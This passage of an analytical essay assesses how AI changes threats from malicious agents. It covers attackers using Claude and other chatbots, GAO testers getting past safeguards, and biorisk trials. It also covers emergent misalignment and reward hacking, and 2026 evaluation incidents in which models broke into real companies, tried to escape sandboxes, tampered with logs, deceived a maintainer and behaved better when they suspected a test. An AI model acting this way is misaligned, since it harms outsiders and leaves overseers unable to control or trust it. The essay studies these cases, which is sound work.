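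They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the person, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any one is missing. Guru and colleagues add them to notice cases with no known victim or no clear intent. In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working attack program that spreads by itself. The beginner is not a malicious agent but would still get a score.

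A high score therefore means that a case deserves attention, not that an attack succeeded. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Collecting data from a computer they had broken into | 55.9% |
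| Moving to other computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it while inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it to move between a victim's computers averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Over the year, activity shifted a little from preparation to live operations. Tool-building became 12% less common, and exploring the user accounts on a hacked system became 8.9% more common.

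Technical skill was a surprisingly weak guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what was left. Squaring that gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

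The way accounts entered the sample could produce both results even if the attackers did not change. Suppose the company had good records on 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones in the first half-year, so a third of the sample was riskier. If it then learned to ban low-risk users sooner, before they left much of a record, it might have good records on only 39 of them in the second half-year. If the number of riskier accounts stayed at 50, their share of the sample would rise to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

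Selection could also make skill look less useful than it is. Unskilled people whose attempts went nowhere probably left too little detail to be worth analysing, so the unskilled people in the sample would mostly be those who got far.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their sample can't establish this, because it is a selection from one company's bans and misses anyone who switches to another company's model. The shift towards live operations is better evidence, and it supports the claim that some attackers now give AI work they used to do themselves.

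### AI agents in place of a team

One attacker scored the maximum of 100. Anthropic disclosed the attacker's espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them, including government targets in several countries. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

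The campaign looked ordinary by the usual measures. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. This group differed because it had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions.

A state intelligence service can already hire good hackers, so the campaign mainly shows that AI can save it labour. Weaker groups would gain more from the same savings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The attackers included a Russian espionage group, criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, and a Chinese-speaking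 group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations. Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, though not beginners. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their suppliers, in the clearest case of one person doing a team's work. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management service and broke into at least four websites using a previously undocumented flaw. The attacks ran for a month on stolen access to Claude, so other customers paid for them. A few years ago, investigators who saw this much activity would probably have looked for a group, but Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates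 who is behind it.

That case harmed people's privacy, but nobody died. Anthropic's other new category of misuse is closer to mass violence. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a third missile in several versions. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

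The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because members came back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell had a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell could keep using the simulation software it had already built, which works without Claude.

Kallenborn and Ackerman counted the need for accomplices as a protection, and both cases bear on that need. Copies of an AI model can replace some accomplices, particularly programmers and analysts. They did not replace the people in Yemen who had rocket hardware and knew how to handle it. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and relevant expertise. The protection has therefore weakened most for attacks carried out entirely with software.

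It is hard to say how much AI helped the attackers in any of these cases. Anthropic judges this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it cannot observe the same attackers working without AI. It also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical.

Attackers go to considerable trouble to get access to AI models, so they presumably find that the models help them. This behaviour is a useful substitute for measuring that help directly. Criminals steal access to models, sell it through brokers and use it to run further attacks. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed.

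### Boko Haram's AI units

Attackers in Nigeria also thought AI was worth the effort. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has split into two rival factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both factions had set up special units to question AI systems, turn the answers into advice for commanders and train others. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had five to 20 people.

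Foreign jihadists, including some linked to the Islamic State, had taught them. At one session they trained between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters. The foreigners also supplied laptops and helped with accounts and subscriptions. The interviewees named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When a system refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal or asked their foreign contacts for help.

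Ordinary fighters generally had no access. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who sent back the answers. In this case an existing organisation controlled AI much as it would control a stock of weapons, although discussions of dangerous technology often assume that AI will spread power to anyone with a telephone.

The interviewees said that AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better planned. One recalled that the group lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an attack, and that AI then helped convince them that 20 were sometimes enough. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died practising, and eight made the jump.

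Juelich did not try to measure uplift, and she doesn't say that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence is what her interviewees remember, and they may credit AI with improvements that came from the foreign trainers or from experience. HSToday dates the training sessions between 2023 and 2025, but ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so anything they said about 2025 was probably second-hand. But if they left in 2024, they were using models much weaker than those of late 2026.

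The study is good evidence that a violent group can organise itself around AI, and fair evidence that the group benefited. It gives no reason to think that AI increased the number of attackers, since both factions were fighting long before they had chatbots. Some interviewees said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but according to ADF Magazine, neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harmouch (2026), in the Washington Quarterly, traces al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons over nearly three decades, up to its recent publications. AI did not create jihadists' interest in these weapons, but it could affect whether they acquire or use them.

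### Lone attackers and chatbots

Individuals have also used chatbots before attacks. American police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device (Breaking Defense, 2026). The bomber, a serving special forces soldier, was the only person who died. Court papers about the Palm Springs clinic bombing in May 2025 describe questions about explosives put to an AI chat program.

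In Canada, a school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), begins with the arrest of a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning.

The number of such cases will rise even if AI has no effect on violence. If a third of adults use chatbots, about a third of attackers will have used one, and investigators will find the conversations. A better test is whether attacks have become more common or more deadly as chatbots spread. The totals show no such increase so far. Worldwide deaths from terrorism were at a record low in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. But wars account for most of those deaths, so the total could easily hide a small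 increase in lone attackers.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 to see how much help an attacker could get from them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two of the systems produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, each within 12 hours. The investigators triggered the safeguards on all four systems but got past them with common techniques. They judged the plans feasible after doing research, surveilling the places named and interviewing experts.

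None of the information was new, but according to GAO, AI assembled it in hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months. That speed could matter a lot for an impulsive attacker, because someone who has to spend two months planning has time to change their mind, tell a friend or attract the police.

GAO's four tests are much stronger evidence about safeguards than about what an angry teenager could do. Professional investigators ran the tests, GAO did not ask a comparison group to plan the same attacks with a search engine, and nobody tried to carry out the plans. All four leading products had protections that failed against persistent users, which agrees with what former Boko Haram members told Juelich. Her interviews didn't cover the latest safeguards, but the GAO tests took place only months before the results came out.

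### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of knowledge

A feasible plan to bomb a crowd, even if carried out, would do far less harm than the catastrophes Torres, Sotos and Bostrom had in mind. The agents most likely to want such a catastrophe would probably need a biological weapon, and the usual fear is that AI will supply the knowledge they lack. Whether that would help them depends on whether a lack of knowledge stopped earlier groups.

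Aum Shinrikyo is the best case because it had almost everything else. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited science and engineering graduates. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released them several times without killing anyone. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which killed at least seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

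Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the programme, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). Some of the failures the report describes came from ignorance. For example, the cult released a strain of anthrax that is harmless to people. A competent adviser might have pointed that out, and a modern AI system could have done the same.

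Other failures had little to do with a lack of knowledge. The leader, Shoko Asahara, put loyal followers in charge, and the hierarchy that funded the weapons also distorted judgements of whether they worked. Members who objected risked isolation or death. Accidents were frequent. The cult rushed its preparations for the subway attack because it expected a police raid, which lowered the quality of the sarin. A cult leader can ignore an AI adviser that tells him a plan is bad.

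A person who knows a procedure also needs skill to carry it out. Laboratory workers learn much of this skill by practising beside someone experienced, but the cult had to acquire it in secret. Danzig and colleagues think the chemical programme did better than the biological one partly because chemical weapons require less of this skill.

Later groups did no better with more resources. At its height the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were still crude. So knowledge was one bottleneck among several. If AI removes only the knowledge bottleneck, the chance of success rises, but by a smaller factor than the price of expert advice has fallen.

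### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this directly. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried a series of safe tasks that together resemble the work of constructing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

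Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled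 their chances.

Small gains at each step can compound. If AI made each of three successive steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, finishing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The completion figures in this trial show no sign of this, but they are too small to rule it out.

The trial's bigger limitation is that the novices used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released several generations that are much better at long technical work, and people have become more practised at using them. The trial is the best direct evidence on biological uplift for novices, but it does not establish an upper limit on what a novice could do with a model from December 2026. It also did not test trained biologists, who could gain more from AI because they can already do the manual work, or less because they need less advice.

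### How likely specialists think a biological attack is

Shortly before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a leading team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and about 14% at the higher rate.

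Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but by the time the institute published their answers, a test of an OpenAI model suggested that it already had. The specialists had given their higher risk estimate, which assumed AI at that level, before anyone had run the novice trial. That trial suggests that good written answers improve laboratory work less than many people had assumed. A specialist who knew both results might reasonably choose a figure between the lower and higher estimates.

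With strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders, the median forecast fell back to 0.4%, almost the level without the AI advance. GAO's tests and Juelich's interviews didn't examine biological weapons, but they make it harder to assume that the AI safeguards will hold. DNA checks don't depend on an AI company noticing what a customer wants.

Customers' intentions are especially hard to judge in biology, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack. Even a conversation that looks alarming may come from a student, a novelist or someone testing the safeguards. Suppose a million people a year ask an AI model for advanced help with viruses, and ten of them intend harm. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of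 those it flagged would be malicious. The number of accounts banned for biological misuse would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of would-be attackers.

Biological misuse is one of the seven areas in Anthropic's September report. According to the report, in 2025 the company considered its models far below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate a known weapon. It no longer says that its current models are far below that level.

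Anthropic has a lower risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These decisions concern what a model could do for someone if no safeguards were in place. No developer has published an estimate of how many people would want that help and could use it.

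### Familiar weapons and the first large attack

Most attackers may never want such help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier but not to transform terrorism overnight. He notes that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade and that terrorists often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. The anthrax letters of 2001 required expertise and killed five people, while a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

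Recent history also supports the sceptics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction, and that fear helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Over the following two decades terrorists built only crude chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, but only the explosions killed people.

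Every failure in this record happened while expertise was scarce, so the record is a good guide only as long as AI doesn't lower the barriers a great deal. The record also comes from groups that wanted to win something. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, with no territory to rule or supporters to impress afterwards, has less reason to prefer a gun that can kill 49 people to a weapon that could kill many more.

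In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich argues that attention to catastrophic weapons has distracted people from the everyday use of AI that is already making armed groups more effective. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she writes that members of Boko Haram told her they had started using AI years earlier, while governments were slow to recognise the danger. Her argument is compatible with the sceptics' doubts about catastrophes, because AI can make existing attackers more capable, and perhaps lead to many deaths, without helping them obtain a weapon of mass destruction.

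She nevertheless contributed to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 with the AI researcher Stephen Casper as first author. A pre-mortem assumes that a disaster has happened and works backwards to its causes. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack will occur. Stating them in advance makes it harder to explain the attack afterwards in whatever way is convenient. They can only be checked if an attack happens, so a decade without one would neither confirm nor refute them.

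Some useful evidence could arrive sooner. Researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models and enough people to detect a doubling of success. AI companies could pool their records of banned accounts, which would show whether attackers are multiplying or moving from one product to another. Police and courts could record whether attackers who used a chatbot already had relevant training, as the Las Vegas bomber did. If people with no training, money or accomplices repeatedly carried out attacks that used to require all three, that would be the strongest sign yet that AI is increasing the number of dangerous people as well as helping those who were already dangerous.

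## 2025 and 2026: AI systems that cause harm themselves

The people who attacked others with AI in 2025 and 2026 intended the harm, but an AI system can also do harm that none of its users wanted. Torres listed superintelligence among the dangerous agents because it would make its own decisions.

A person can tell an AI system to do harm, its developers can train it into hostile behaviour (perhaps by accident), or it can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task. All three have happened, but it is doubtful that any of these systems is a malicious agent, because a malicious agent has to intend serious harm.

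Nobody can observe a machine's intentions directly, so a practical test for malice is whether the system would still cause the harm if doing so didn't help with its task. A courier who runs people over to save time is reckless, but making a detour to run them over would be malicious.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT from Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's models break a goal into steps and carry them out online. The user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It looked up powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI model, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter, but it harmed nobody.

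It makes more sense to treat the user as the omnicidal agent, though possibly a joking one, and ChaosGPT as the tool, even if those instructions, taken literally, made ChaosGPT omnicidal. Destruction was its assigned task, and it would have carried out a harmless task in the same way. ChaosGPT was harmless because it wasn't capable of much. If a far more capable system without safeguards became widely available, anyone who wanted everyone dead could give it the same instructions.

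### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it hostile in general. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice.

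The model gave misaligned answers of this kind about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the share was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to the model's usual behavior.

Three comparison models helped to narrow down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code gave no hostile answers, so extra training on code was not enough to produce them.
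- A model trained on the same insecure code gave almost none when the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered more than the code itself.
- A model trained to accept harmful requests did accept them far more often, but it was rarely hostile when people asked it ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of safeguards.

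Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. It gave hostile answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model was safe.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even though each training set covered only one subject.

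*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), traces part of the cause to a pattern of activity inside the model that is also strong when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Models became more hostile when the researchers strengthened this pattern and less hostile when they weakened it. A language model probably learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and rewarding it for secretly sabotaging a user's code strengthens the kind of character who would do that. This would also explain why the computer security class made such a difference. Nobody can yet reliably predict which training data will cause this effect, but Wang and colleagues removed most of the effect by training on a few hundred good examples.

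These models come closest to malice, because their hostility served no purpose in the conversation. However, most of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and the same model usually gave a normal answer when asked again. An agent that aimed to end civilisation a fifth of the time and to be helpful the rest of the time would struggle to carry out a long plan.

In a related experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model took harmful actions as well as giving harmful answers. They trained it on real programming tasks where it could cheat by earning a high score in a way its developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of tests. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable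 in those tasks, much as requesting the insecure code for a class had made it acceptable.

### The security tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they release it. In a common exercise called capture the flag, testers give the model a fictional target and ask it to break in and find a hidden piece of information. They usually switch off the safeguards against hacking to learn what the model could do without them. The testing company Irregular built such exercises for several AI companies, and a configuration error left some of the exercises connected to the real internet.

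Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and added another in September. It had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access but hadn't said which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
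| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's credentials to enter its database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down | Concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

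The damage was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, and the public repository removed the package within an hour. But the models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run without anyone stopping them, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

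Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test by Irregular. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

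During testing in May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing passwords in one case and using publicly available credentials in the other two. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that Gemini thought the sites were part of the test and stopped each time it realised they were real. Meta and Google did not say in their statements what testers had told the models. OpenAI, whose models were also in an incident involving Irregular, said that testers had told its models they had no internet access.

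### Recklessness without concealment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed what the testers told it. By September, after a closer study, it had instead concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, by continuing a task even when this could harm others.

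Much of the evidence came from the reasoning the models write before each action. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% of it as real.

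A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour, so Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays starting when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11% to 88%, but it still took harmful steps in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was real, it always dropped its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

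The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it appeared. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. But its decisions may not be independent, because a model that has found one excuse to continue might keep using it.

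This model behaved much better when it had an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model's assigned target shut down, and gave the model a command that would end the task without penalty. It gave up every time, within four turns. A model that wanted to cause harm would have continued. This one caused harm as a means to finishing a task, so "reckless" describes it better than "malicious".

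Anthropic found no attempt in its four cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other AI systems or pursue a separate goal, but that finding does not cover everything Mythos 5 has done. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and other models with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

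In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the prompts had wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed, but the model also broke the limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed. It deceived people without anyone asking it to, as a way of solving a test, though AISI has not established to what extent it thought those people were fictional.

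### OpenAI's agents and reward hacking

OpenAI's most serious incident was different because its models broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during tests in July, the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

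Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answer. The grader did not check this, so days of intrusion into another company's systems gained them nothing. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they also tried to tamper with logs, so the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases did not extend to every incident that summer.

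OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model responsible had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Anthropic then tested whether such training could cause a similar attack by running nine models through a simplified simulation of the incident. One was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and the eight ordinary models never did. As in the experiments on emergent misalignment, a bad habit learned on narrow tasks spread to more serious behaviour. The result does not establish that reward hacking caused the real attack, which involved a different company's model and a much more complicated situation.

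### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Later Claude models have taken harmful actions less often in tests. In Anthropic's simulation of an impossible hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, and Claude Opus 5, another newer model, did so in 31%. Anthropic was still concerned that the newer models did this at all.

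Good test results can also be misleading. Anthropic warns that, as models become more capable, they may recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave better during the test.

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could behave differently in ordinary use. For example, a model might suspect a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and behave well in all 96, but misbehave in three of the other four. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 3%, but its rate when it doesn't suspect a test would be 75%. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time regardless of its suspicions would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two.

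A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. Every time Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in Anthropic's simulation, it had written, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. A model might reasonably attack a fake company and leave a real one alone. But Mythos 5 had attacked real companies for the same stated reason, so Anthropic could not dismiss these failures.

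Testers can try to measure how well a model recognises tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI gave four models simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and separately studied whether the models could tell testing from real use. Good behaviour in a test is more informative if the model could not have recognised the test. More realistic tests would help, but it is hard to make a simulated company that a highly capable model cannot recognise as fake. Connecting the test to real companies would solve that problem, but the risk of real harm would be unacceptable.

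### Many goals, the same means

None of these systems had the long-term ambitions that people fear in a superintelligence. The main argument that more capable systems will develop dangerous ambitions builds on instrumental convergence, which Torres also relied on, and does not depend on anyone giving them a hostile goal:

1. A capable AI system pursues some goal over a long period.
2. Money, information, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.
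3. A system that plans well will therefore try to get them, even if nobody told it to.
4. People want some of the same resources and might switch the system off or change its goal, so they are potential obstacles.
5. A system much more capable than people could overcome them.

*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, 2024) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers, and it would prove fewer theorems if someone switched it off.

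The 2026 incidents include small examples of step 3. Mythos 5 spent part of its run looking for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register the email address required to publish its package. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. In both cases, though, the models were seeking these resources for a test that would end within days, and Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of its test environment.

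Critics have questioned most of the steps. The AI researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers could build very capable systems without the kind of goals the argument assumes, which would stop it at step 1. The law professor Peter Salib points out that a machine might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure that the improved version would keep its goals. Another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, objects that the consequences of most imaginable goals matter little, because developers and training data will constrain which goals real systems have.

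Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object instead that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals and revise foolish ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* judges the case for existential risk from AI suggestive but not conclusive. It notes that a horse has goals and does useful work without relentlessly pursuing a single outcome, and useful machines might be similar. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which seek money and influence but have not destroyed humanity. And a superhuman machine would face people with powerful AI systems of their own. These objections make catastrophe less likely, but they are weaker against a system far ahead of every other machine and every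 person.

### Fixing failures after finding them

People who expect less trouble can point out that most runs in these tests went as intended, and that a clear instruction often stopped the harm. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the named targets. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time.

Developers can also use training to correct failures they know about. Anthropic had created training exercises that rewarded Claude for accepting that a task was impossible, but it left them out of the final training of Mythos 5 because it doubted their quality and its employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower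 is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems) in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

The improvement has not been steady, partly because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. In the simulation of an impossible hacking task, the newer Mythos 5.1 still acted harmfully more often than the older Opus 4.6, which did so in 21% of runs. The decision to leave out the exercises also shows why a known remedy may not be enough. A company has to choose to use it, and customers may prefer a more obedient or persistent model to a cautious one.

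Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and one of the company's monitoring systems would probably have missed the attack even afterwards. When researchers gave that monitor the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when they removed the reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, caught the behaviour.

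### From these models to a superintelligence

These incidents are good evidence that a superintelligence could attack people without hating them. Several models from different companies harmed outsiders, or tried to, to pass tests, and the same carelessness would have been more destructive in more capable models. The incidents also weaken the hope that a model clever enough to understand a rule will reliably follow the rule's purpose.

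These results are much weaker evidence of how likely a superintelligence is to be dangerous. Nearly all of them come from a few companies' language models, under conditions that encouraged hacking. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's test, but that is no reason to expect the same rate in ordinary conversations. Developers might build a superintelligence by other methods, and its goals might be better or worse than those of current models.

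Whether repairs will keep succeeding is also hard to predict. Anthropic could study Mythos 5 and train later models differently because the attack did little damage and the model remained under its control. If a superintelligence made a comparable mistake, its developers might not be able to correct it. But developers who keep finding and fixing such faults in weaker systems may learn enough to prevent that mistake.

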